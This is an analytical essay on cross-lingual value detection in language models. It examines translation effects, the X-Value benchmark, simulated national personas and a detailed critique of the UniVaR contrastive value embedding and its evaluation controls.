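Translation can remove evidence of a value. French "tu" and "vous" both become "you", so a sentence may lose a sign of respect or familiarity that bears on the value conformity–interpersonal. A translator may also have to choose between meanings that the writer didn't choose between. German "Sicherheit" can mean safety, security or certainty, and translating it as "security" gives a word list or classifier stronger evidence of the value security than the German did.

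Translating every text into English makes the original language less obvious but does not necessarily hide it, because translations contain translationese, traces of the original language such as unusual word order or phrasing. A classifier could use these traces, along with the names of people and places, to guess the original language and therefore which team annotated the text. DeepL translated seven of the languages into English and Google Translate handled Hebrew, so the Hebrew texts may also carry traces of a different translation system.

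But translation also lets researchers use models trained mainly on English and combine examples from all nine languages in one vocabulary. That may be why the English-only models did so well despite whatever the translation lost.

The annotators labelled the original texts, and the contest attached the same labels to the translations. If a translation drops the phrase that justified a label, a program that labels the English correctly is scored as wrong. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking annotators to label a sample of the translations without seeing the originals. They could also translate English sentences into another language and back, and count how often a detector's labels change.

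Even ValuesML's check for consistency between languages relies on translation. Scharfbillig and colleagues translated the highlighted passages into English, grouped those that shared at least half their words, and asked the language leaders to review groups with conflicting labels. This finds conflicting labels on passages about similar news events, but it will miss them when two passages express the same value in different words.

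### Value concepts inside multilingual models

A multilingual classifier can transfer what it learns between languages only if the underlying model represents a value similarly in each. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* for seven values, 16 languages and three model families. They took the vectors a model computes while reading a text and looked for a direction that corresponds to each value.

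In a simplified example where each text's vector has two numbers, English descriptions of fair acts might average (0.8, 0.3) and those of unfair acts (0.2, 0.5). Subtracting the unfair average from the fair one gives the direction (0.6, −0.2), and a text whose vector lies further along it is more likely to describe a fair act. The concept has transferred if the same direction also separates fair from unfair acts described in Swahili. If separating them takes a different direction, the model represents fairness differently in the two languages.

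Xu and colleagues found value concepts in many languages, but the concepts were not fully consistent. They transferred in only one direction between languages with a lot of training text and languages with little. The team could also influence how a model handled values in other languages by using the model's dominant language as the source. This suggests that a model's concept of fairness in a less common language may partly come from English. Scores would then look stable across languages even where the local meaning of fairness differs from the English one.

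The models in that study are now more than two years old. Later work has mostly tested what models write or decide. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2025 studies in which models' moral judgements shifted with the language of the question, and introduces a larger test of its own.

### X-Value tests a different skill

X-Value tests whether a model can judge if an answer's values are appropriate. It has 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages, including Arabic, Urdu and Vietnamese. The questions come from sites such as Reddit, Quora and Zhihu. Some answers come from the same sites and others from language models, including models with their safety training removed.

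X-Value's annotators pass or fail each answer, which is a different task from identifying the values it expresses. For example, one Indonesian question asks whether the economy would surge if indigenous forests were completely logged. The annotators fail an answer that first agrees and then explains why logging is a bad idea, because it opens by endorsing a harmful premise. A value detector should report the values in that answer, perhaps power–resources and universalism–nature. X-Value uses Schwartz's theory only to choose its seven broad topics, and its answers have no labels for individual values.

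The annotators first classify each issue as consensus or pluralism. Consensus issues have a broadly accepted legal, scientific or ethical standard, either worldwide or within a region. On these, an answer must follow the standard without excusing misconduct or steering the reader by leaving out facts. Pluralism issues have no single accepted standard, so an answer must respect local laws and sensitivities, include the important viewpoints and avoid pushing one side. Every answer is also checked sentence by sentence for problems such as invented facts and insults. An answer that fails any of these checks is considered inappropriate.

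This split is a reasonable way to avoid imposing one country's opinion on every question. But deciding that an issue is settled is itself a value judgement. Women's right to inherit equally, for example, might be settled by an international standard but contested within a particular region. An annotator who considers it contested will penalise an answer for omitting the opposing view, while an annotator who considers it settled would penalise an answer for including that view.

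For each language, two native speakers judged the answers and a third settled disagreements. If at least four of five language models flagged an answer that the annotators had passed, the annotators rechecked it. Chen and colleagues then tested 17 models, ten from leading developers and seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

Given only a definition of the task, the ten leading models were right about 69–76% of the time. This is a weak result, because the published figures imply that about 65% of the answers are inappropriate, so a program that labeled every answer inappropriate would score 65%. Giving the models the annotators' checklist raised accuracy to 74–83%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest. Stronger models released since then might do better.

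The checklist also made the models stricter. It raised the share of unacceptable answers that GPT-5.2 rejected from 58% to 95%, but lowered the share of acceptable answers it passed from 92% to 37%. When one failed check is enough to reject an answer, a model that fails acceptable answers slightly too often on each check will reject far too many of them overall.

Averaged over the ten models, accuracy with the checklist ranged from 77% on gender equality and human rights to 82% on political power and governance. The range across languages was wider. Arabic and Thai had the highest averages, at 85%, while English averaged 78% and Vietnamese 75%.

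Chen and colleagues suggest that models do better in some languages than others because of differences in training data. The share of acceptable answers in each language's test set may matter as much. Spanish was GPT-5.2's best language without the checklist, at 83%, and its second worst with it, at 68%. The checklist can't have made the model worse at Spanish, but a stricter judge rejects more acceptable answers, so it loses accuracy where there are many of them. The smallest Qwen model, which rarely rejects an answer, scored 69% in Spanish and 45% in Chinese, which also suggests the Spanish set contains more acceptable answers than the Chinese one. The questions differ between languages too. Translating one set of questions and answers into all 14 languages would make the comparison cleaner, although some questions would make little sense outside their own region.

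### Simulated nations

Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 question-and-answer pairs while playing ten people from different national backgrounds, to show that cultures disagree about values. Every pair of personas agreed on less than 90% of the answers. The Arabic and Russian personas each agreed with the German persona, and with the French one, on less than 70%.

No one from those countries took part in this experiment. The percentages measure differences between Gemini's predictions of how people would judge, and these predictions may exaggerate national differences because stereotypes are common in the model's training text. The results also identify the personas by language codes, which don't always specify a country, since Arabic is an official language in more than 20. X-Value's human annotations don't show whether people from different countries would judge the same answer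 differently, because native speakers judged only the answers in their own language.

Using one persona per nation also hides disagreement within nations. If two Germans chosen at random agree on only 70% of the answers, 70% agreement between a German and a Russian doesn't indicate a cultural difference. Researchers would need many people from each country to judge the same answers, just as Hanel and colleagues asked Brazilian and British students about the same acts.

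## How can a model learn a representation of values without value labels?

UniVaR learns a representation of values from the source of each text, without value labels. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (2024; revised version published at NAACL 2025), Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues collected about a million question-answer pairs from eight language models and trained a network to give similar vectors to answers that the same model wrote in the same language.

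No one has to decide which values an answer expresses, so the method avoids the disagreements found in labelled collections such as ValuesML. But it captures values only if values are what a model's answers in one language have in common.

### Why not describe values with 19 numbers?

Researchers often study a language model's values by giving it a survey. Hofstede's scheme yields six scores and Schwartz's yields 19. Cahyawijaya and colleagues, who count ten dimensions in the World Values Survey, argue that none of these surveys has enough dimensions to give a full picture. Their broad idea of human values includes human rights, Confucian ethics, Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, social etiquette, and the empathy people expect from a health assistant.

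Schwartz would classify several of these as norms rather than values. The argument is weaker for values in his sense, because the researchers who looked for values missing from his list found none. Nineteen scores can also describe many outlooks, since even scores limited to low, medium or high allow more than a billion combinations.

A longer vector can hold distinctions that are lost in 19 scores, but it can also hold information unrelated to values. Its numbers aren't matched to named values, so we can't look up how much weight a model gives to tradition.

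### Splitting a model into values and everything else

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that its training sets. Cahyawijaya and colleagues write these as θ and assume that

θ = φ(ϑ_value, ϑ_other)

Here ϑ_value stands for the factors behind the model's values, ϑ_other for factors such as wording, syntax and style, and φ for the unknown way they combine. If we could reverse φ, we could read a model's values directly from its parameters. No one knows how to do this, and the developers of closed models such as ChatGPT don't publish the parameters. UniVaR therefore works from the model's answers.

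The split between values and writing habits is easier to write down than to find in a text. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague who pads their expenses, and a chatbot lists considerations on both sides without recommending anything. The answer could reflect a writing habit or a value such as not upsetting others, and it could easily reflect both.

### From 87 values to a million answers

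The team began with 87 values from sources such as the World Values Survey, Hofstede, Schwartz and the psychologist Milton Rokeach. They instructed GPT-4 to write 50 scenarios for each value that would bring out personal and regional differences without naming a region. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, turned the scenarios into questions. After checking the questions by hand, the team kept 4,296 of a possible 4,350. Mixtral then paraphrased each one four times, which brought the total to 21,480.

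One of the questions asks whether you would rather work overtime to finish a project or delegate tasks to protect your work-life balance. NLLB, a translation model, translated the questions from English into the study's other languages, 25 in all. Each language model answered in the languages it supports, and NLLB translated the questions and answers back into English.

The paper's illustration of this question contains a mistake. The Chinese answer from ChatGLM and the Arabic answer from Jais both choose overtime because the task is part of the speaker's responsibility, but one of the English translations prefers to delegate. This is probably a mistake in drawing the figure, but a real translation error of this kind would reverse the value in an answer, and no later step in the pipeline would detect it.

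The questions are meant to be "value-eliciting", which rules out arithmetic but not ethical dilemmas. The 2024 version defines these as questions that models with different values answer differently. This definition is too loose, because two models would also describe a sunset differently. Some of the questions also ask about facts more than priorities, such as whether women "in your society" are encouraged to pursue interests outside their domestic duties.

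UniVaR's training uses only eight of the study's 15 models and 12 of its 25 languages. The team kept the other seven models, including ChatGPT and Llama 3, for testing. The eight training models each support between one and all 12 of the training languages, for a total of 42 model-language pairs. If every pair answered all 21,480 questions, there would be 902,160 answers, close to the paper's figure of about a million.

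All eight models answered in English, but only Aya answered in Japanese or Turkish. The training data for those two languages therefore can't show whether a pattern is typical of the language or of Aya.

### What should the embedding keep?

Cahyawijaya and colleagues state their goal as finding the embedding Z that maximises

I(ϑ_value; Z) − H(Z)

The first term is mutual information, the amount of information Z contains about the model's values. The second is entropy, the total amount of information in Z. The aim is to keep the information about values and exclude everything else, an idea known as the information bottleneck.

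Suppose half of all models put the community first and half put the individual first, so it takes one bit to record which. An embedding that records only this scores 1 − 1 = 0. A second embedding also records whether the model writes long or short sentences, which takes another bit and is unrelated to its values. This embedding scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the formula penalises the irrelevant detail as intended.

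But an embedding that gives every text the same vector contains no information, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0. Taken literally, the formula gives this useless embedding the same score as the one that records the model's values. *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which supplies much of UniVaR's theory, avoids this problem by first requiring the embedding to keep as much relevant information as possible, and only then removing the rest.

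The flaw does no harm in practice, because UniVaR's training doesn't use this formula. No one can observe ϑ_value, so no one can calculate how much an embedding reveals about it.

### Two views of one model

Training uses a second sample of text as a substitute for the hidden values. It draws two sets of question-answer pairs, called views, from one model-language pair, such as Mixtral in French. The 2024 version compares this to photographing one person's face from two angles. A network called an encoder turns each view into a vector, and training adjusts the encoder to increase the mutual information between the two vectors. The encoder starts as Nomic Embed, a general-purpose embedding model with 137 million parameters.

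Information that appears in only one view does not help match the two, so the encoder should learn to ignore it. Cahyawijaya and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. If the model favours saving the greater number both times, both views share that judgement. The researchers expect the phrasing and sentence structure of the two answers to be independent, so training should discard them.

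For this to work, each view has to reveal nearly everything about the model's values that the other does. Tsai and colleagues call this the multi-view assumption, and it is a strong assumption when each view contains only a handful of answers. If one view covers overtime and recycling while the other covers religion and obedience to parents, each contains information about values that the other lacks. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of this kind of learning, warns that removing what the views don't share can then make the embedding worse. UniVaR could lose a model's attitude to obedience in this way, because only some questions bring it out, while it would keep a writing habit that appears in every answer.

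### The loss, step by step

UniVaR's training is a form of contrastive learning. It uses a loss called InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The loss sets the encoder a multiple-choice test. UniVaR processes batches of 64 pairs of views, and for each first view the encoder has to pick out the matching second view from the 64 in the batch. The loss for one first view is

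loss = −ln( e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + … + e^(s₆₄/τ)) )

where s₁ is the similarity between the first view and its match, s₂ to s₆₄ are its similarities to the other candidates, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Training reduces the average of this loss over the batch.

Suppose there are three candidates, with similarities of 0.8 for the match and 0.6 and 0.2 for the others, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 8, 6 and 2, and raising e to these powers gives about 2,981, 403 and 7. The match's probability is 2,981 divided by the total of about 3,392, or 0.88, so the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity, so with a temperature of 1 the same similarities would give the match a probability of only 0.42 and a loss of 0.86.

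The loss also pushes each unmatched text away in proportion to its share of the total, so the push is about 55 times as strong for the candidate at 0.6 as for the one at 0.2. In UniVaR, the closest unmatched candidate may be another model's answers that give the same advice for the same reasons.

To see what InfoNCE has to do with mutual information, we can work out how a perfect guesser would play the game. Call the first view c and the N candidates x₁ to x_N. The match comes from the same source as c, so it follows the probabilities p(x|c). The other candidates are random texts and follow p(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the match is

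P(i) = r(xᵢ) / (r(x₁) + … + r(x_N)), with r(x) = p(x|c) / p(x)

The ratio r measures how much more likely a text is given c than in general. If a kind of answer makes up 1% of all texts but 20% of those from c's source, its ratio is 20. The probability that a candidate is the match is its ratio divided by the sum of all the candidates' ratios. If three candidates have ratios of 20, 4 and 1, the first has a probability of 20/25, or 0.8. The loss uses the same formula with e^(s/τ) in place of r, so it is lowest when e^(s/τ) is proportional to r.

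Mutual information is the average of ln r over matched pairs. The ratios of unmatched texts average 1, so the N − 1 of them in a batch add up to about N − 1. When N is large, the lowest possible loss is therefore about ln N minus the mutual information. A real encoder can't beat a perfect guesser, which gives the bound

mutual information ≥ ln N − loss

Reducing the loss raises this lower bound, but the bound is a poor measure of mutual information. With 64 candidates it can't exceed ln 64, about 4.2, however much the views have in common. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version measured mutual information well but didn't produce more useful embeddings. So we shouldn't read UniVaR's loss as an amount of value information,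 but this weakness needn't make the embedding worse.

UniVaR's batch size causes a different problem. Each batch has 64 pairs of views drawn from only 42 model-language pairs, so some model-language pairs must appear more than once. If a batch contains two samples from Mixtral in French, the published formula treats each as a wrong answer for the other, even though UniVaR assumes that they have the same values. The training code might exclude such cases.

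### Why did five answers per view work best?

The number of question-answer pairs in a view varies at random between one and a maximum, λ. The team trained versions with a λ of 1, 5, 20 and 80, which had accuracies of 18.7%, 20.4%, 20.0% and 18.0% on the UniVaR identification test with k-NN. A λ of 5 had the highest accuracy, although 20 had a slightly higher F1. The gap between those two is small enough to be chance, but the results suggest that a moderate λ works better than 1 or 80.

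A single answer is weak evidence of its source, because a source's answer about overtime may have almost nothing in common with its answer about religion. When a view contains several answers, the encoder can learn what recurs across them. But very large views make the matching easier and give the encoder little training on short texts, even though it is tested on one question-answer pair at a time. If every size from 1 to λ is equally likely, one view in five has a single answer when λ is 5, compared with one in 80 when λ is 80.

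Experiments on other contrastive methods fit this explanation. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) reports that embeddings are often most useful when the two views share neither too much nor too little information. It recommends views that share only what the task needs. For values, creating such views is harder than choosing how many answers to use.

### What counts as having the same values?

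In UniVaR's training, two texts count as sharing values if the same model wrote them in the same language. Cahyawijaya and colleagues base this assumption on earlier studies, in which models answered differently in different languages and usually came closer to a culture's views when prompted in its main language. They add that prompting in that language doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the culture, and that current models lean towards English-speaking cultures.

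Those studies show that a model's values can differ between languages. UniVaR's training treats them as different in every language, and treats any two models' values as different too. If Mixtral and Aya both answer in English that work-life balance matters more than overtime, training pushes the representations of their answers apart. If Mixtral recommends delegating in one English answer and long hours in another, training pulls those two together. A value detector should do the reverse in both cases. Kim and colleagues later used value labels to train an embedding that matches texts that support or oppose the same value.

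The best defence of UniVaR's signal is that differences between individual answers average out. If Mixtral in French puts the community first in most of its answers, this tendency helps to identify its answers, and training rewards the encoder for detecting it. The same is true of any other tendency that recurs in those answers.

### What else do the texts share?

Writing habits are one such tendency, and they are distinctive enough to identify a model almost every time. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text. They then repeated the test with altered versions of the texts, training a new classifier for each version.

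| What the classifier was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original text | 97% |
| The text translated into Chinese | 92% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91% |
| The words in random order | 89% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bold type | 73% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 20% |

ChatGPT often used words such as "certainly" and "overall", and gave more detail than Claude, which often opened by referring back to the user's text. The prompts were general, and the answers covered subjects such as cooking salmon and winter sports in the Pyrenees, so differences in values are unlikely to explain much of the accuracy.

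One of UniVaR's two safeguards against such clues is to translate everything into English, which hides the original language and changes much of the wording. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this won't hide which model wrote a text, since their classifier was nearly as accurate on translated texts. Clues such as the level of detail and the choice of points can survive translation.

Translation also adds clues about the original language. Answers written in English never pass through NLLB, so any trace of machine translation shows that an answer was not written in English. Translation quality also varies by language. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, NLLB scores 68 from French into English but 55 from Japanese. The questions may contain even more clues than the answers, because they are translated into the other language and back. If a question returns from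 Hindi with slightly odd wording, every model that answered it in Hindi has that wording in its training text.

The other safeguard, paraphrasing, varies the questions but doesn't change the style of the models' answers. The published paper says that the team paraphrased the question-answer pairs, but according to its appendix, Mixtral paraphrased only the questions, before the models answered them.

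Having one model rewrite every answer would be a stronger safeguard. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that a language model's paraphrase changes a text's style much more than its content, and pulls the style towards the model's own. Even so, Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 91% of the time after another model had paraphrased the texts.

Training can't remove such clues. Tsai and colleagues proved that an embedding that keeps everything the two views share must also keep shared information that is irrelevant to the task. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge this, so they try to remove irrelevant similarities from the texts beforehand. The loss rewards capturing values and style equally if both help to find the match. A later paper, *CALM* (2026), describes UniVaR's embedding as focusing on values and not style, which is the aim of the design but isn't guaranteed by the loss.

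Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to recognise which piece of audio came next in a speech recording. Linear probes on the network's vectors then identified speech sounds with 65% accuracy and picked the speaker out of 251 people with 97% accuracy. The network wasn't trained to identify speakers, but a voice stays the same from one moment to the next, so recognising it helps to find the match. A chatbot's style similarly persists from one answer to the next.

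The speech experiments also suggest a partial remedy. In one version, all the wrong candidates came from the same speaker as the right one, so recognising the voice no longer helped. For UniVaR, a batch of only Aya's answers in its 12 languages would make Aya's general style useless for finding the match. A batch of French answers from different models would do the same for the traces of translation from French. But no single batch could remove both clues, because two texts count as a match when they share both a model and a language.

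## Does UniVaR's identification test measure values?

UniVaR's identification test measures how well an embedding reveals which language model wrote an answer, and in which language. UniVaR does much better on it than general-purpose embeddings, but a program could match its score by recognising languages alone. Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran two controls to check for such shortcuts. The results suggest that UniVaR picks up something specific to questions about values, but this could be a model's way of giving advice rather than the values behind the advice.

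### How the test works

The test questions come from the World Values Survey, the PVQ-RR questionnaire, the GLOBE survey of managers, and the everyday situations in ValuePrism. Much of this material isn't in question form, so Mixtral turned it into questions such as "How important is it to have ambition in life?" All 15 models then answered in the languages they support, with the same translation steps as in training.

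By the paper's count, this gives 127 model-language pairs. The embedding turns one question and its answer into a vector, and a simple classifier predicts which model-language pair produced the answer. The k-NN version takes a vote among the 50 nearest labelled answers. Scores are averages over the pairs, so each pair counts equally however many answers it has.

| Embedding | k-NN | Linear probe | Probe, top 5 | Probe, top 10 |
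|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Nomic Embed (UniVaR before its training) | 1.0% | 7.1% | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| BERT | 1.8% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 42.2% |
| LaBSE | 4.0% | 11.8% | 32.2% | 47.5% |
| UniVaR | 20.4% | 18.7% | 45.8% | 61.7% |

The last two columns show how often the right pair is among the probe's top five or ten predictions. LaBSE, a multilingual sentence embedding, is the best of the seven general embeddings in the study. UniVaR's k-NN accuracy is five times LaBSE's, but its probe accuracy is only 1.6 times as high.

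The gap is wider for k-NN, probably because general embeddings place texts on the same topic close together. Suppose the new text is ChatGPT's French answer about whether to give all your money to charity. Its nearest neighbours in LaBSE will mostly be other models' answers about money and charity, so the votes are spread over dozens of pairs. A linear probe can learn to give little weight to the numbers that vary with the topic. The scores for Nomic Embed fit this explanation, since its vectors already held some information about the source that k-NN couldn't use. UniVaR's training added to this information and made it affect the distances between texts much more.

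UniVaR also has an advantage over the other embeddings because it was trained to tell 42 of the pairs apart. The paper doesn't report separate scores for those pairs and for the seven models left out of training. If UniVaR were right 50% of the time on the 42 pairs and 5% on the other 85, its average would still be about 20%.

UniVaR's results are similar for all four sources of questions, with k-NN accuracy between 17.5% and 21.5%. The values in the World Values Survey and PVQ-RR overlap most with those behind the training questions, yet UniVaR did no better on them overall than on GLOBE and ValuePrism. Cahyawijaya and colleagues reasonably conclude that UniVaR generalises to new questions and values, but a model's style could carry over to new questions in the same way. On ValuePrism, UniVaR leads LaBSE by only 20.6% to 16.2% with a linear probe.

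### Why a perfect value embedding could do badly

Suppose four chatbots answer a question about vaccination. A and B stress free choice, while C and D stress the duty to protect others. An embedding that records only values gives A and B one vector and C and D another. A classifier that tries to identify the chatbot from its vector can then only guess between two, so it is right half the time.

If A and C also begin their answers with a disclaimer, an embedding that records both the value and the disclaimer can identify all four, which doubles the score even though the embedding captures values no better than before.

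Chatbots often express the same values. One question in the study is about killing everyone within a mile to save a thousand babies. ChatGPT, answering in Indonesian, and JAIS, an Arabic-English model answering in Arabic, both reject the plan, and most other chatbots presumably would too. A good value embedding should put these refusals close together, which would make their sources hard to tell apart.

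Nobody knows what a perfect value embedding would score on this test, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. The same problem affects evaluations of later embeddings, such as CALM, that use UniVaR's score as a baseline.

### What would a program that knew only the language score?

The paper doesn't report what a program could score by recognising only the language or only the model, but both scores can be calculated. Suppose a program always recognises the original language and guesses among the models that answered in it. If nine models answered in French, it would be right for one-ninth of each model's French answers, which adds up to one model-language pair's worth of correct answers. The same is true of every language, so with 25 languages and 127 pairs, it would score 25/127, or about 20%. With 15 models, a program that always recognises the model and guesses the language would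 score 15/127, or about 12%.

UniVaR's scores of 20.4% and 18.7% are close to the language-only figure, but that doesn't mean UniVaR recognises only languages. LaBSE's probe score matches the model-only figure to one decimal place, probably by coincidence.

The top-5 scores are more informative. A program that recognised only the language would include all four models that answered in Korean among its five guesses, but only five of the 15 that answered in English. The calculated figures below are approximate because they rely on the paper's table of models and languages, which gives 115 pairs, not 127, and includes Turkish, which is missing from the paper's table of 25 languages.

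| Method | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recognises the language, guesses the model | 23% | 74% | 96% |
| Always recognises the model, guesses the language | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| UniVaR with a linear probe | 19% | 46% | 62% |

UniVaR does not behave like either program. If it recognised languages almost perfectly and had no other information, the right pair would be among its top five guesses far more often than 46% of the time. It probably has partial information about both the language and the model. For example, a program with no information about values would be right 20% of the time if it recognised the language half the time and then picked the right model in 40% of those cases.

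UniVaR's errors would help to show what it has learned. If most of them had the right language but the wrong model, UniVaR would mainly be recognising languages. If most were confusions between model-language pairs that had given the same advice, that would be good evidence that it captures values. The paper doesn't report this breakdown, but Cahyawijaya and colleagues have released their evaluation code, so other researchers could produce it.

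### Does UniVaR recognise models from any kind of answer?

The first control used questions that have little to do with values, such as a request to implement a search algorithm in Python. The questions came from LIMA, a collection of general prompts and answers. If UniVaR relied on patterns that appear in everything a model writes, it should identify the sources of answers to these questions too.

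UniVaR mostly couldn't identify the source of these answers. Its k-NN accuracy fell from 20.4% to about 2.6%, while LaBSE's rose from 4.0% to 6.6%. LaBSE's result shows that the answers contained clues to their source, but UniVaR made little use of them. This is the best evidence that UniVaR is more than a general detector of writing style.

The result is more impressive because a model's style usually carries over from one kind of prompt to another. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four open models apart on one collection of prompts, and the classifiers were 88% to 99% accurate on other collections. Accuracy was also above 90% when the models had to write in plain text or keep to one short paragraph. An embedding based on style should therefore have kept more of its accuracy on the LIMA questions.

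However, those classifiers were trained on broad collections of prompts, whereas UniVaR was trained only on answers to questions about values. It may have learned to recognize habits that appear mainly in advice, such as listing both sides or telling the user to see a professional. For example, ChatGPT's English answer to a question about an experimental vaccine began by saying that an AI assistant can't give personal medical advice. A model is unlikely to say this when it writes a search algorithm, so recognizing the habit would help UniVaR on the main test but not in the control.

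The control also reports only k-NN accuracy, which can miss information that a linear probe would find. Nomic Embed's k-NN score on the main test was close to chance, even though its probe score was nine times chance. A probe on the LIMA answers would show whether UniVaR has lost the information about their source or still contains it but gives it little weight. In the 2024 version of the paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues wrote that writing and translation artefacts "partially" affect UniVaR. In the published version, they omit that remark and call the drop in accuracy clear evidence, though the figures are the same.

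### Does translation into English hide the language?

The second control tested whether UniVaR can recognise the original language of a translated text. The team took English translations of speeches from the European Parliament, where the speakers' values shouldn't reveal much about their language. In one version, the embedding received a translated sentence on its own. In the other, the sentence appeared in a question asking for a paraphrase, followed by an answer, a format closer to UniVaR's training texts.

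| Embedding | Sentence alone | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (word vectors) | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Nomic Embed | 16.4% | 21.7% |
| LaBSE | 14.7% | 24.0% |
| BERT | 17.2% | 27.0% |
| UniVaR | 8.4% | 17.1% |

UniVaR had the lowest score on single sentences, and only GloVe scored lower in the question-and-answer format. UniVaR scored below Nomic Embed in both, so its training seems to have reduced its sensitivity to these traces of translation. This counts in UniVaR's favour, because the training could easily have increased that sensitivity.

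But UniVaR's accuracy doubled when the text looked like its training data. The top-5 scores suggest that the test covers about nine languages, in which case guessing would be right about 11% of the time. UniVaR would then be no better than chance on single sentences, but clearly better than chance in the format that matters for the identification test.

The speeches are also an easier control to pass than NLLB's translations of chatbot answers would be. Single sentences contain few clues to the original language, and the European Parliament's languages are more alike than Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. UniVaR was also trained on NLLB's translations, and the identification test uses them too, so any patterns in them that it learned to recognise would help it there. The translated speeches come from another source and may not have the same patterns.

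The original language of a translated text is much easier to recognise when the text is longer. Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021), in *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, translated texts from nine languages into English and mixed them with original English texts. A classifier then predicted which of the ten languages each text came from, using only short sequences of characters. For texts of 5 to 50 words, it was right 34% of the time with Google's translations and 44% with Microsoft's, compared with 10% for guessing. For texts of more than 1,000 words, its accuracy was above 99%.

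Many of the chatbot answers that Cahyawijaya and colleagues print are 40 to 100 words long, so they probably contain at least as many clues as the shortest texts in that experiment. Some of the classifier's success may have come from names, since the texts were news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. Topic is also one clue to the language of a German article about Berlin, but the chatbots in UniVaR's test all answer the same questions.

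A better control would use the LIMA questions or other neutral material, translate the answers with NLLB, and have a probe on UniVaR's vectors identify only the language. In the main test, researchers could also give UniVaR the original English questions, which would remove one obvious clue, the odd wording introduced by translation.

### Does the map match human cultures?

Cahyawijaya and colleagues also mapped the models' values by plotting the embedding of each answer with UMAP, which reduces long vectors to two numbers while trying to keep near neighbours together. They then placed the result beside the 2023 Inglehart-Welzel map.

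Answers in the same language tend to form one cluster on UniVaR's map, even when they come from different models. UniVaR's training pushes different models' French answers apart, so those answers must have something in common that keeps them close despite the training. It could be the values in French texts that both models learned from, or traces of translation from French.

The arrangement of the clusters looks plausible as a map of cultures. But most of it also has an explanation that doesn't involve values.

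| On UniVaR's map | Explanation from values | Explanation from language or translation |
|---|---|---|
| German, French and Spanish are close | Shared European values | They are related western European languages |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean are close | Confucian and Buddhist values | They are three of the four languages that NLLB translates worst into English |
| Indonesian, Malay and Arabic are close | Islamic values | Indonesian and Malay are very similar, but Arabic is unrelated |
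| English is far from French, German, Italian and Spanish | English-speaking countries form their own group in the surveys | Only English answers skip machine translation |

Traces of translation can produce groups like the first one. *Found in Translation* (2017) reconstructs the family tree of languages from translated texts, which can work only if translations from related languages resemble each other. Its classifiers also distinguished original English from English translations with over 95% accuracy, using only common function words or the order of parts of speech. The passages were about 2,000 words long, so the figure would be lower for shorter texts such as chatbot answers.

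English was also the easiest language to recognise in the experiment by Murauer and colleagues. On short texts translated with Google, their classifier correctly identified 178 English texts, compared with 86 Spanish, 72 Dutch and 57 German ones. An embedding with no information about values could therefore separate English from its European neighbours. Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute the separation to colonisation and migration, as the World Values Survey does for the countries themselves, but they don't test the simpler explanation that the embedding detects differences unrelated to values.

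The closeness of Arabic to Indonesian and Malay is the best evidence for the cultural reading, since Arabic isn't related to either language. It would be more convincing if similar comparisons gave the same result. Tagalog, the main language of the mostly Catholic Philippines, is related to Indonesian and Malay. If religion matters more than language, Tagalog should be further from Indonesian than Arabic is. Persian should likewise be close to Arabic, although it is more closely related to French. The paper doesn't discuss the position of Tagalog or Persian. Malay is also a weak example, because ChatGPT is the only model listed as answering in it.

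The team judged the match between the maps by eye. They didn't report how often a random arrangement would look equally good, or specify in advance which clusters should appear. The match is also imperfect. The Inglehart-Welzel map puts Germany in Protestant Europe and France and Spain in Catholic Europe. Spanish has a single cluster on UniVaR's map, while Spain and Mexico are in different regions of the survey map. UMAP also preserves close neighbours better than long distances, so the distance between English and French on UniVaR's map may mean little.

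The two maps also have different axes, so readers can compare only which groups are near each other. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) avoids this problem by building its map from the answers of World Values Survey respondents, scored on Schwartz's ten values, and then placing language models on that map.

Researchers could measure the distance between each pair of UniVaR's 25 languages in the full embedding, which would give 300 distances. They could then test whether differences between the countries' survey answers predict these distances after accounting for how closely the languages are related and how well NLLB translates them. If the survey differences didn't predict the distances, the resemblance between the maps would be no evidence that UniVaR captures values.

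The positions of Aya's and JAIS's answers on the map count against translation as the whole explanation. Both models learned from a lot of translated text, and their answers are close together whatever language they used. NLLB translated Aya's French and Chinese answers just as it did other models', so traces of its translations should have kept the French answers apart from the Chinese ones. UniVaR's training also pushed Aya's answers in different languages apart. Cahyawijaya and colleagues infer that translation-heavy models express similar values in every language, with less connection to local culture. That is plausible, though a strong writing style common to all of Aya's answers would also place them close together.

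### Do the distances match the values in the answers?

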